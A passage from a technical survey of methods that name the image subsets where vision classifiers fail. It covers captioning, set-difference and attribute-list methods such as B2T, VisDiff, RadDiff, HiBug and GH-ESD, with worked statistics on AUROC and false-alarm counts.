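Kim and colleagues repeated the search with five captioners. All of them produced "man", "forest", "bamboo" and "beach", but they differed on finer details. Only ClipCap produced "rainforest" and "lake", while BLIP, CoCa and BLIP-2 produced "ocean". LLaVA produced neither "woods" nor "ocean" and was the slowest, taking 1.90 seconds per image compared with 0.13 for ClipCap. Combining several captioners would therefore give a longer list of keywords. However, a person's sex and the background of a photograph are hard to overlook, so the captioners' agreement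 on these is weak evidence that they would agree on smaller attributes.

Replacing YAKE with simple word counts gave mostly the same keywords. Replacing CLIP as the scorer kept the ranking similar but changed the scale of the scores. "Face" scored −0.28 with CLIP and 1.46 with BLIP-2, so the threshold of 1.0 doesn't carry over between scorers.

The method fails on chest X-rays at the first step, captioning. ClipCap produced captions such as "broken nose" for the X-rays and "city from the air" for satellite images. Kim and colleagues conclude that fields like medical and satellite imaging need specialised captioners.

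Newer captioners also produce characteristic wording. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), a classifier was 99.53% accurate at telling which of four models had written a caption, where guessing would give 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often mentioned lighting, and Gemini 1.5 Pro often mentioned perspective and resolution. B2T's subtraction should give such words low scores because they fit correctly classified images equally well, but they still take up places among the 20 candidates.

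Errors tied to something in the picture are harder to remove. In *Symbal*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026) describe a model that reports an enlarged heart whenever an X-ray shows a pacemaker. If a classifier failed on patients with pacemakers, mining this model's captions would produce "enlarged heart" as a candidate name, and the scorer might confirm it if it had learned the same association. Symbal looks for such errors by grouping similar statements from the captions, finding the group that matches its images worst, and naming what those images share. It identified the planted error in 63.8% of 420 test datasets, so an auditor could use it to screen captions before mining them, but not to guarantee that they are free of such errors.

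Whether a captioner uses the word "man" can depend on other objects in the image. *Hide and Seek* (2026) measured how the gendered words in captions changed when an object in the image was hidden. Ties made nine of ten captioners more likely to use male words, and cakes made seven of ten more likely to use female ones.

### Naming what the model relies on

*Say My Name* (Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues, 2024) reverses B2T's approach. For each class, it combines the images that the model correctly assigns to that class with those wrongly assigned to it. If landbirds on water are classified as waterbirds, the feature they share with the real waterbirds is probably the water.

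The method selects ten representative correctly classified images, captions them and the misclassified images with a large captioning model, and keeps words that occur in at least 15% of the captions. A text encoder turns each caption into a vector. The vector for a class is the average of two means, one for the correctly classified images and one for the misclassified images. Subtracting the average over all classes removes what the whole dataset has in common. The candidate names are the keywords closest to the resulting vector, excluding words that describe the class itself.

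For waterbirds, the top words were "sea" (0.55) and "ocean" (0.54), and for landbirds they were "tree" (0.37) and "forest" (0.36). For blond hair in CelebA, the top word was "woman", followed by "makeup" and "lipstick". These words name the attribute the model relies on, so the auditor doesn't have to invert them.

Ciranni and colleagues suggest that "sea" may score higher than "tree" because water is easier to learn, but the arithmetic doesn't support this kind of comparison. With only two classes, subtracting the overall average makes the class vectors exact opposites. In the full list from one run, for example, "sea" scores 0.53 for waterbirds and −0.53 for landbirds. Both words are therefore measured along the same line, and the difference between their scores may reflect the text encoder more than the classifier.

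Their check is more independent than B2T's because it uses the datasets' own group labels. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 95.7% when birds appeared on their usual background and 47.1% when they did not. On CelebA, the corresponding figures were 92.8% and 68.1%. This confirms that the broad attributes, background and gender, matter, but doesn't test whether lipstick or boats matter separately.

Nails and mushrooms, two ImageNet classes that a classifier often confused, were a harder case. The keywords for nails included "metal" and "rusted", which are ordinary properties of nails, so the method rightly suggested no spurious attribute. The researchers saw in the images that both objects had a bulge on top of a thinner body, but the captions had not described this shape, so the method did not explain the confusion.

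To make bias appear in the captions, *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) trains an image generator that exaggerates a dataset's usual pairings of class and attribute, then counts the words in captions of the generated images. As with FACTS, the resulting keywords describe the dataset's bias, which the audited model may not share.

### Captioning only the region that the model used

A captioner normally describes the whole image, including parts that had no effect on the prediction. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) first applies GradCAM to the audited model, producing a heat map of the regions that raise the model's score for a class. It then masks the rest of the image and runs B2T on the masked images. Using the audited model to choose what gets captioned partly answers Konforti and colleagues' objection to names from a separate model.

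To test the idea, they compared heat maps from a blond-hair classifier with outlines of the hair and the face. In images that went against the usual pairing of hair and gender, the heat maps overlapped more with the face. Masking raised B2T's precision-at-10 from 0.92 to 0.97 on Waterbirds and from 0.64 to 0.70 on CelebA.

The heat map shows where the evidence is but not which property of that region matters. A face shows sex, age and make-up at once, so the captioner still has to choose among them. Marani and colleagues add that the method can't detect attributes without a location, such as noise or a brightness difference between two scanners. It would also miss the absence of a chest drain, which has no location either.

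In the same comparison, Domino reached 0.87 on CelebA and B2T reached 0.64. But Kim and colleagues had reported that B2T was much better than Domino at picking out blond men. They ranked all images instead of checking the top ten, and they limited Domino to two slices. These differences probably explain the disagreement.

### From keywords to sentences and reports

Single keywords lose the relations between things, so *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model whole sentences instead. The method maps the classifier's internal features into a shared image-text space and subtracts the average for misclassified images from the average for correctly classified ones. The 100 or 200 sentences closest to this difference describe what the misclassified images lack. GPT-4o uses them to propose attributes to test.

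This direction suits chest drains. For pneumothorax in the CXR14 collection, the sentences mentioned chest tubes, and the classifier detected about 98% of the pneumothorax cases that matched this attribute and 31% of those that did not. LADDER matches images to an attribute by their similarity to the text, in the same space it used to choose the sentences, so the method itself may produce part of this gap too. On Waterbirds, LADDER also proposed flight as an attribute, and accuracy was 97.3% for flying waterbirds and 68.6% for other waterbirds. If the classifier uses flight as a sign of a waterbird, that would explain the poor accuracy on landbirds "in flight" that B2T's score had hidden.

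The choice of captioner had a modest effect on LADDER's results. Across four captioners, worst-group accuracy after retraining varied by 1.7 points on Waterbirds and 2.9 on CelebA, and GPT-4o gave the best result on both. On chest X-rays, sentences from real radiology reports worked better than descriptions from specialised captioners.

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, also use real reports. They find slices with Domino's mixture model and compare the reports in each slice with those of correctly classified images from the same class. The comparison uses TF-IDF, a word count that gives less weight to words found in most documents. They then check each word against the images using a similarity difference like B2T's.

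One test used pneumothorax classifiers trained on data in which tubes and other devices mostly appeared in patients without the disease. The extracted keywords consistently included words such as "tube" and "line". Another test used corrupted labels for frontal X-rays, and the extracted keyword was "portable". Portable machines take frontal images, so the keyword points to the right group, but an auditor who took it literally would investigate the machine. Counting single words also ignores negation, so "no tube" adds to the count for "tube".

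In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to object detectors, which can make both correct and wrong predictions on the same image. They caption individual regions and turn recurring details, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person, into hypotheses about where the detector fails. A vision-language model then rates how well each region fits a hypothesis. They keep the hypothesis only if errors become more likely as the fit improves, a test that "very distant cars" failed.

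They also found that hypotheses from captions alone reached a precision-at-10 of 0.21, while those a language model proposed from a task description reached 0.62. The two sources combined reached 0.73, and only 14% of the patterns overlapped. In this benchmark, captions alone were a poor source of names, but they supplied some that the language model had not proposed.

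## Proposing and ranking differences between two sets of images

The task is to find descriptions that are true more often of image set A than of image set B. A language model can read captions from both sets at once and suggest whole phrases, whereas B2T extracts single keywords. If A contains the audited model's errors and B the images it classified correctly, each description is a candidate name for an error slice. Both sets should come from the same class, because otherwise the description may only name the classes that are hardest to recognise.

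The usual solution is to have a proposer generate descriptions from a few images and a ranker score each description on all the images.

### Origins in text

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) developed this pipeline for text in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. They gave GPT-3 five samples from each of two groups, asked how the groups differed, and repeated this with other samples until they had 60 hypotheses. A second language model then compared pairs of texts, one from each group, and answered questions such as whether the first text was "more positive". A hypothesis scored well if the first group's text fit it better in most pairs.

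They tested the system on 54 classification tasks for which people had already described the positive class. A small GPT-3 model without a ranker produced a matching or nearly matching description in 7% of the tasks. Adding the ranker raised this to 31%, fine-tuning the proposer raised it to 61%, and using a larger proposer raised it to 76%. In 7 of the 13 tasks where the best system failed, its closest description was strongly correlated with the right one but had a different meaning, in the way that "people need shelter" is correlated with "there is an earthquake".

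Zhong and colleagues tested one result for causation. On a spam dataset, the system had reported that spam contained more hyperlinks. They ran ten of their own messages with links through a spam classifier trained on this data. It marked all ten as spam, but none after they removed the links. The sample is small, but the test changed only the named attribute, so it showed that the links caused the errors.

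Two groups usually differ in many ways, only some of which matter to the auditor. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore added a stated goal to the prompt in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*. They tested their system, D5, on 300 synthetic problems in which the groups differed in two respects, such as topic and language, but only one was relevant to the goal. With GPT-4 as the proposer, D5 found the relevant difference in 27% of cases. The rate fell to 15% without the goal and to 8% without the ranker.

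D5's ranker also exaggerated differences. In airline reviews, it estimated the gap in how often two groups "mention lack of legroom" at 0.38, while human raters estimated it at 0.16 on held-out reviews. Zhong and colleagues warn that D5 finds correlations, not causes.

*GSCLIP* (2022) brought the idea to images, with a language model to generate explanations and CLIP to select among them.

### VisDiff

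The best-known version for images is VisDiff, which Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*. They tried three kinds of proposer, each of which received 20 random images from A and 20 from B:

- The image-based proposer arranges all 40 pictures in one grid and asks a vision-language model what distinguishes the top half from the bottom half.
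- The embedding-based proposer averages the image vectors of each sample, subtracts one average from the other and has a language model turn the result into words.
- The caption-based proposer captions each picture with BLIP-2 and gives the two lists of captions to GPT-4, which never receives the pictures.

Each proposer runs three times on fresh samples and suggests ten descriptions per run, which makes 30 candidates. More runs brought little improvement. Larger samples made the results worse, perhaps because language models overlook details in long prompts.

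They also compared three rankers. The first uses a vision-language model to classify whether each image contains the described feature, and the second uses a language model to do the same from each image's caption. Both give only yes-or-no answers. The third gives a graded score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the description and the image. It also takes much less computation. For 30 candidates and 10,000 images, the first two rankers each need 300,000 answers, whereas CLIP encodes each image and each phrase once, for a total of 10,030 encodings.

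### What the ranking score measures

VisDiff computes an AUROC from the CLIP similarities, the same quantity as the AUC of the X-ray classifiers. Suppose A contains three misclassified waterbirds, B contains three correctly classified ones, and the candidate is "a bird among bamboo". The similarities are 0.31, 0.28 and 0.25 in A and 0.27, 0.22 and 0.20 in B. The images at 0.31 and 0.28 score higher than all three in B, and the one at 0.25 scores higher than two. The image from A therefore scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs between A and B, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

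A score of 8/9 means that a random error is closer to the phrase than a random correct case 89% of the time. With so few images, this is weak evidence that the phrase is related to the errors, because an unrelated phrase would score 8/9 or higher one time in ten.

The score also doesn't show how common the attribute is. Suppose CLIP could detect the attribute perfectly, giving one similarity to every image that has it and a lower one to every image that lacks it. Let p_A and p_B be the shares of images with the attribute in the two sets. Counting ties as half a win,

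AUROC = 0.5 + (p_A − p_B) / 2

A small but serious slice can therefore score low. For example, an attribute present in 10% of the errors and none of the correct cases would score only 0.55, even though the model gets every image with that attribute wrong.

The score also doesn't determine the performance gap. For example, an attribute present in 30% of errors and 10% of correct cases has an AUROC of 0.60. If the model is right on 95% of 10,000 images, 150 errors and 950 correct cases have the attribute, so accuracy on those images is 86%, about 9 points below overall accuracy. If the model is right on only half of the 10,000 images, 1,500 errors and 500 correct cases have the attribute, so accuracy on those images is 25%, or 25 points below overall accuracy.

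VisDiff discards candidates whose similarities do not differ significantly between the sets, using a threshold of 0.05. With 30 candidates, one or two would pass on average even if the sets did not differ. D5 uses a stricter threshold of 0.001 and holds out half the data for checking, a precaution that also suits image audits.

### Results on PairedImageSets

To compare these designs, Dunlap and colleagues built PairedImageSets, which has 150 pairs of image sets, 50 at each of three difficulty levels. GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each pair, one per set, and the researchers collected the top 100 web search images for each sentence. One easy pair is dogs versus cats playing in a park, a medium one is SUVs versus sedans on a road, and a hard one is people practising yoga versus meditating in the mountains. GPT-4 also graded the answers, giving 1 for a match and 0.5 for a partial match, so the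 figures below are average scores for the top-ranked description rather than percentages of exactly right answers.

| Proposer | Ranker | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (BLIP-2) | CLIP | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Images (LLaVA-1.5) | CLIP | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Images (GPT-4V) | CLIP | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | Questions about captions | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
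| Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | Questions about images | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | CLIP | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The evidence for the CLIP ranker is strong, since it beat both alternatives at every difficulty level with the same proposer. The evidence for captions is weaker, since GPT-4V did better on easy pairs, equally well on medium ones, and worse on hard ones by two pairs out of 50. Dunlap and colleagues chose captions because they did best on the hard pairs and cost less. Counting the best of the top five descriptions, the chosen version scored 0.99 on easy pairs, 0.86 on medium and 0.80 on hard.

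These sets are much cleaner than a set of errors, since nearly every image in A shows the attribute and nearly every image in B lacks it. Swapping 30% of the images between the sets lowered the top-ranked score on hard pairs from 0.63 to 0.49. The loss is modest, but an attribute present in 70% of one set and 30% of the other is still very easy to notice.

They also applied VisDiff to real errors. Set A contained the ImageNet photographs that two standard classifiers both got wrong, and set B the ones they got right. The top descriptions were "humanized object items" and "people interacting with objects". To check them, the researchers used an object detector to find people, and compared accuracy in classes where about half the images contained a person. One classifier scored 67.2% with people and 70.0% without, and the other 68.8% and 72.3%. The descriptions therefore identify a real weakness,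 but accuracy falls by only three or four points, so these images wouldn't count as an error slice under the ten-point margin used earlier as an example. The comparison also doesn't identify the cause, since photographs of people may contain more objects overall, and only one label counts as correct.

### Chest X-rays

Unmodified VisDiff hardly works on X-rays. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 57 pairs of chest X-ray sets whose differences radiologists had approved. One of the easy pairs compares patients who have a pleural tube, a kind of chest drain, with patients who don't. VisDiff's top-ranked description scored 1.75% on average, equivalent to one correct answer out of 57.

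The researchers then replaced or added one component at a time:

| Version | Right description ranked first | Right description anywhere in the list |
|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | 1.8% | 29.0% |
| Captions from a radiology model | 9.7% | 78.1% |
| CLIP-style ranker trained on X-rays | 29.0% | 78.1% |
| Prompts written for radiology | 29.8% | 84.2% |
| Images given to the proposer alongside captions | 33.3% | 86.8% |
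| Ten best descriptions fed back for another round | 45.6% | 86.0% |
| Close-ups of relevant regions (full RadDiff) | 47.4% | 90.4% |

The second column of figures shows that the difficulty lies in ranking. With captions from a radiology model, the right description was usually on the list, but the general CLIP ranker seldom put it first. Replacing the ranker tripled the top-ranked score without adding any candidates. Even the full system ranks the right description first only about half as often as it finds it, so a radiologist should read well past the first line. On the 13 hard pairs, the top-ranked score was 23%.

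Shen and colleagues also audited a classifier that predicts patients' race from X-rays. They compared images it confidently labelled White with those it confidently labelled Asian. The descriptions for the first group included implanted devices and abnormal findings, while seven of the top ten for the second described normal lungs. They conclude that the classifier relies on these features instead of anatomy and underdiagnoses Asian patients. The evidence doesn't firmly support either claim. The classifier predicts race, not disease, so its predictions can't show underdiagnosis. The groups may also differ in how ill the patients were, and nobody tested whether removing a device from an image changes the prediction.

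### Street scenes

A photograph of traffic contains many objects, so a description of the whole scene can easily miss the relevant one. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares individual objects, each cut out with some of its surroundings and marked with a red box. It also replaces VisDiff's models with newer ones that anyone can download and run.

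With these models, captions no longer had an advantage. On 180 pairs of sets from web searches, the image-based proposer scored 0.73 and the caption-based one 0.70. On 60 pairs from driving datasets, sorted by human annotations, the image-based proposer scored 0.56 and the caption-based one 0.60. The researchers attribute the change to vision-language models that accept many separate images, so the pictures no longer have to be shrunk into a grid.

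Another test made the differences rarer by adding unrelated images to both sets. Scores stayed stable until about half the images were unrelated, then fell rapidly. This matters for safety because serious cases can be extremely rare. In one driving dataset, only 42 of 784,444 annotated vehicles are ambulances.

One comparison, between pedestrians in Singapore and Boston, had no known answer. Annotations and public statistics supported all eight top descriptions, most of which were about construction work. But the scores went as low as 0.54, close to the 0.5 a meaningless phrase would get. If the ranker detected attributes perfectly, a score of 0.54 would mean that the attribute was eight percentage points more common in one set of images than in the other.

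### Building a description step by step

*ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2025) describes each set separately, building the description through a series of questions. A language model generates a question about ten random images, such as what colours the desert has, and summarises the answers as a hypothesis, such as "golden yellow". The system then uses WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, to generate a more general version, "warm colour", and alternatives that would contradict it. It uses CLIP to test whether the supporting or the contradicting words fit each image better. The system keeps the most specific version that at least 80% of the images support, and generates the next question about it.

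When the researchers gave the resulting descriptions of both sets to VisDiff's proposer and ranker, the top-ranked scores on PairedImageSets rose to 0.90 on the easy level, 0.77 on the medium level and 0.66 on the hard level. The gains equal one pair each on the easy and medium levels and two or three pairs on the hard level.

The 80% rule works well for these uniform sets but poorly for a classifier's errors, because it would leave out an attribute present in 30% of them even if the classifier failed on every image with that attribute. An auditor could lower the threshold or first divide the errors into clusters, as Domino does. Riccio and colleagues also report that CLIP sometimes confirms false hypotheses or rejects true ones, and that WordNet's alternatives aren't always mutually exclusive.

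### Where the names go wrong

Captions can omit the difference between two sets of images. BLIP-2's captions were too general to distinguish cupcakes topped with buttercream from cupcakes topped with fondant. In another case, GPT-4 described the captions instead of the images and proposed "repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption". Dunlap and colleagues suggest asking the captioner about details that matter in the domain, which helps only if the auditor has some idea of what to look for.

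A proposer can also miss rare attributes when the sample is small. Suppose it needs three examples in a sample of 20 before it suggests a pattern. It will get them 96% of the time if the attribute occurs in 30% of the errors, but only 8% of the time if it occurs in 5%. Three runs raise the 8% to 21%. The ranker can't recover a missed attribute because it only scores the proposer's suggestions.

Conversely, a sample may by chance show a difference that doesn't hold for the whole set. The ranker removes many of these, which is why it raised VisDiff's score on hard pairs from 0.54 to 0.61. Truetsch and colleagues tested a vision-language model that proposed and ranked differences in a single step, without a separate ranker. When they shuffled two sets completely, so that no real difference remained, the model still named the original difference in 35% of cases.

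The CLIP ranker has trouble with relations, counts and negation. Dunlap and colleagues found that it often ranked correct descriptions such as "a plant to the left of the couch" too low. PairedImageSets contains no differences in position, so scores on it do not reflect this weakness.

One reason is that people rarely mention spatial relations, negation or counts in captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge collection used to train open versions of CLIP, describe a spatial relation that the image shows. Negation also appears in 0.1% and counts in 1.7%, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. More data and larger models did not fix the problem. Replacing CLIP with a model that answers questions may not fix it either, since the open models they tested, which included both kinds, scored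 on average 54 points below people on tasks involving these concepts.

The way CLIP compares images and text adds to the difficulty. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no CLIP-like embedding space scored by cosine similarity can meet their conditions for representing basic content and also those for any of spatial relations, negation or which attribute belongs to which object. They first show that the vector for an image of two objects must point in the direction of the sum of the two objects' vectors, so it can encode little about how the objects are arranged. The result rules out a perfect ranker based on such a space, but it does not show how often a real one makes mistakes.

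Measurements suggest that CLIP loses some kinds of information more than others. According to *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), CLIP's text vectors keep 94% of the signal about colour that a plain list of the sentence's words contains, but only 19% of the signal about spatial relations. An auditor can therefore trust the ranker more on "red car" than on "car behind a tree". *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that text and image vectors each retain which attribute belongs to which object, and that CLIP confuses these pairings when it matches text with images.

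Negation matters most when the errors lack an attribute, as when the missed cases have no chest drain. A ranker that responds mainly to the words "chest drain" will score "no chest drain" below 0.5 and discard it. Swapping the sets avoids the negation, because "chest drain" correctly describes the detected cases. D5 and RadDiff's race audit ran the comparison in both directions, and an auditor looking for a missing attribute should do the same.

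## Starting from attributes proposed by a language model

The methods so far start from the errors and look for words that fit them. An auditor can instead start with a list of attributes that might matter, find the images that have each one, and measure the audited model's accuracy on them. For a pneumothorax classifier, the list might include sex, age, X-ray view and chest drain. Language models make this practical because they can write the list, and models that link images with text can fill in each X-ray's values. The auditor then only has to compare average accuracy between groups.

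This way, every slice has a name from the start, and nobody has to interpret a cluster. Absent attributes, which Domino and B2T handle badly, are no harder to find than present ones, because "drain: no" is also a slice. But the search can't find anything outside the list. If drains aren't on it, the untreated patients stay scattered across the other slices.

### A language model suggests and a person checks

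Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, built AdaVision, a tool that keeps a person involved throughout. The user types a topic such as "stop sign", and AdaVision uses CLIP to retrieve matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with text. AdaVision runs the audited model on these pictures, and the user marks a few results as passed, failed or off-topic. For the next round, AdaVision blends the topic's text vector with the vectors of up to three of these images, preferably failures, and retrieves the pictures closest to the blend. This moves the search towards what the failures have in common. A small classifier trained on the user's marks puts likely failures first.

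When a topic is exhausted, AdaVision uses GPT-3 to suggest others. GPT-3 first completes templates such as "List some unusual varieties of stop sign". AdaVision then combines the completions with the topics that have produced the most failures and prompts GPT-3 for more like them. Only some of the suggestions need to be good, because the user can ignore the rest.

Forty people with graduate-level training tested strong models in rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, once with AdaVision and once with a reduced version that searched by topic name alone. With AdaVision, they found nearly twice as many failures, and 12 of the 40 found at least two separate bugs, compared with one person using the reduced version. For example, they found that an ImageNet classifier predicted microwaves on kitchen countertops that had none, and that a commercial detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow.

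The reduced version lacked GPT-3's topics, the automatic sorting and the adaptive retrieval, so the study doesn't show how much GPT-3 contributed. In a smaller experiment that tested the retrieval separately over 12 broad topics, adaptive retrieval found more failures in the first 100 images than a search by name.

AdaVision searches for failures, so the share of failures among its images overstates how hard a topic is. Gao and colleagues therefore estimated failure rates on new images retrieved by topic name. These rates were still well above those for Domino's descriptions. They warn that LAION-5B may not suit medical or satellite images, and that CLIP retrieves less reliably as topics become more complex.

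### Text in place of images

AdaVision needs pictures of every attribute it tests. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) uses sentences instead. Its method, DrML, works on classifiers that take CLIP vectors as input. The auditor gives the classifier the text vector for "a photo of a gadwall in the bamboo forest" and checks whether it predicts "waterbird".

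It isn't obvious that this should work, because CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions of the space. The researchers found that the offset between a picture and its caption is roughly the same vector g for every pair, and that g is at right angles to the directions in which images differ from each other. A linear classifier multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. Since every training image contains the same amount of g, g can't help to tell the classes apart, and a penalty on large weights pushes Wg to zero. For an image x and its caption y, where x = y + g,

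Wx = Wy + Wg = Wy

and the classifier gives the same output for both. In practice the offset varies somewhat. On a task with 80 kinds of object, a linear classifier's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, fell from 0.68 on images to 0.54 on captions. Subtracting the average image vector and the average text vector first raised the score on captions to 0.62.

For Waterbirds, DrML combined 200 species with four backgrounds to make 800 descriptions. In another test, the classifier had to recognise simple shapes after seeing only orange triangles and green squares in training. The table compares the accuracy that DrML predicted from text with the accuracy on real images:

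| Slice | Predicted from text | Measured on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Green triangles | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Pink triangles | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangles | 56.5% | 99.5% |

The first three predictions are useful. The researchers also count pink triangles as a correct discovery, but the classifier recognised almost all of them. An auditor should therefore use images to confirm a slice from DrML before acting on it.

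DrML also measures how much each attribute influences a prediction by comparing descriptions with and without it. "Ocean" raised the predicted probability of "waterbird" by 0.31 on average, and "bamboo forest" lowered it by 0.19. The descriptions differ only in the named attribute, so this is closer to a causal test than comparing two groups of photographs. But it measures the effect of a word, and the pink triangles show that the classifier can respond differently to a word than to the thing it names.

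Zhang and colleagues took their attributes from the datasets' records, which already included the background. They suggest that a language model could write the descriptions instead.

### Tagging every image

*HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu) automates the whole search. The user asks ChatGPT for attributes relevant to the task, such as those that describe human appearance. BLIP, a vision-language model, answers questions about representative images to collect possible values, such as "blonde" for hair colour, and then gives every image one value per attribute. HiBug reports the values and combinations on which the audited model does worse than average. To find spurious correlations, it also checks how strongly the audited model's predictions correlate with each value.

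HiBug was tested on part of Domino's benchmark. In 457 settings with a planted correlation of at least 0.7, it found the planted attribute's name or a synonym 72.6% of the time. The rate rises to 84.9% if another value of the same attribute also counts, such as "female" for "male". In 99 settings with a rare variety, it found the variety's name 66.6% of the time, or 80.8% if narrower names such as "latte" for "coffee" count.

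These rates aren't comparable with Domino's, even though they look much better. HiBug was tested only on the stronger correlations, and its score counts hits without subtracting false alarms. Also, many of the planted attributes concern faces, for which gender, age and hair colour are obvious suggestions.

*PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) takes its list of attributes from the images instead of a language model. A tagging model tags each image, and PRIME keeps the common tags, about 100 per class. It then tries every combination of up to four tags. A combination counts as a failure mode if enough images match it, accuracy on those images is far below the class average, and dropping any one tag gives a group with higher accuracy. The last condition keeps unnecessary tags out of the failure mode's name. For example, a classifier recognised 86.2% of apes overall but only 41.9% of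 those with the tags "black", "hang" and "branch" together.

On 88,400 animal pictures in 17 classes, PRIME found 132 such combinations in under five minutes. It mostly looks for tags whose presence correlates with errors, so it lacks the advantage that an attribute list has when features are missing.

In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) try to improve the list of attributes. They show GPT pairs of images from the dataset and ask how the images differ, and they ask separately what could make the task hard. The answers cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole, whereas the attributes in the original HiBug mostly described the object. HiBug2 also fixes each attribute's possible values in advance. In HiBug, the values for "age" included "young", "teens" and "12", so similar people could end up in different slices.

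Adding an attribute to a slice can only make it smaller, so HiBug2 saves time by dropping any slice with fewer than ten images, along with every narrower version of it. It reports slices on which accuracy is more than 20 points below the model's average. With three attributes per slice and five classes of bear, it found 1,086 error slices for a ResNet18 classifier, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP.

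The 1,086 slices are too many to investigate one by one, but Chen and colleagues point out that some of them share the same fault. When they retrained the classifier on white, sitting teddy bears, accuracy also rose on slices tagged with either "white" or "sitting".

They also compared the worst tenth of slices across models. The overlap was 86% among four object detectors but 31% among the three bear classifiers. They conclude that the detectors mostly fail on images that are hard for any model, while the classifiers' failures depend more on their training data. An auditor could use the same comparison to look for spurious attributes, since a failure shared by every model is less likely to come from one model's shortcut. However, models trained on similar data may share a shortcut, and wrong test labels make every model appear to fail.

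### Hypotheses instead of tags

Like B2T's keywords, separate tags lose the relations between things. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't show whether the bicycle or the person is in front. LADDER and GH-ESD instead test whole statements.

In LADDER, GPT-4o proposes attributes after reading the sentences that best separate correctly classified images from misclassified ones, so the audited model's errors influence which attributes it proposes. For each attribute, GPT-4o also writes several test sentences that describe it in different settings. LADDER averages the vectors of these sentences and compares the average with every image in the class. Images whose similarity falls below a threshold count as lacking the attribute. They form an error slice if their error rate is at least ten points above that of the class.

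This lets LADDER find attributes that a task description wouldn't suggest. In one artificial dataset, images in one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red one, while the boxes in the other class had random positions. LADDER named this arrangement using captions that recorded the positions. Ghosh and colleagues also gave the language model the technical data stored with medical scans, such as the setting that determines whether low pixel values appear black or white. LADDER can't find an attribute that neither the captions nor these records mention.

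LADDER's precision-at-10 was 0.86 on Waterbirds and 0.85 on CelebA, lower than the figures Yenamandra and colleagues obtained for Domino and FACTS. Ghosh and colleagues report a 50% improvement over those two methods on medical images.

GH-ESD's rating c of how well an object fits a hypothesis comes from the raw scores z that its vision-language model assigns to the answers "yes" and "no":

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

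If z_yes is 2 and z_no is 0, then c is 0.88. GH-ESD takes the objects with c above 0.5, sorts them by c, and slides a window along the list. In each window it fits a line relating errors to c, and it keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. With a constant slope of 0.2, the error rate would rise by ten percentage points as c went from 0.5 to 1.

Choosing the steepest window makes a hypothesis more likely to pass by chance. In a window of five objects with values of c from 0.80 to 0.84, a single error on the last object gives a slope of 20, a hundred times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues report a steepest slope of 1.32 for "faces partially hidden by objects", which suggests that their windows were much wider. But they give five objects as an example of the minimum, which is far too few for this rule.

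The GESD benchmark, built to test GH-ESD, uses about 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, traffic and faces. Three researchers studied the errors of four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel. They defined 21 slices for each task, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices. For detection, GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, 0.31 for HiBug and 0.28 for FACTS. HiBug2 stayed at 0.63 when it used the same language model as GH-ESD. For the top five images, GH-ESD scored 0.78 and HiBug2 0.77.

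On segmentation, GH-ESD averaged 0.805. It scored zero on only one slice, surfboards on land, which the segmentation model missed because it relied on surrounding water to recognize them. This is the same kind of failure as waterbirds on land.

GH-ESD also produced only 102 hypotheses, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices. Of the hypotheses, 74% matched an expert-defined slice, compared with 36% for HiBug2, and they covered 90% of the expert slices, compared with 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the matches, but it had also helped write GH-ESD's hypotheses and might favour its own phrasing. GESD is also cleaner than the data in a real audit, because its designers replaced every error outside the 42 slices with the correct answer.

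### How many slices would appear by chance

Suppose an auditor has ten attributes with four values each. Single attributes define 40 slices, and pairs of attributes define another 720 (45 pairs with 16 combinations of values each). If the auditor tests all 760 slices at a 5% threshold, about 38 will look significantly worse even if the model is equally accurate everywhere. Combinations of three attributes would add 7,680 slices and about 384 false alarms.

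Real error slices are hard to distinguish from false alarms. If ten of the 760 slices are truly harder and the test detects eight of them, the other 750 produce about 38 false alarms, so fewer than one in five flagged slices is real.

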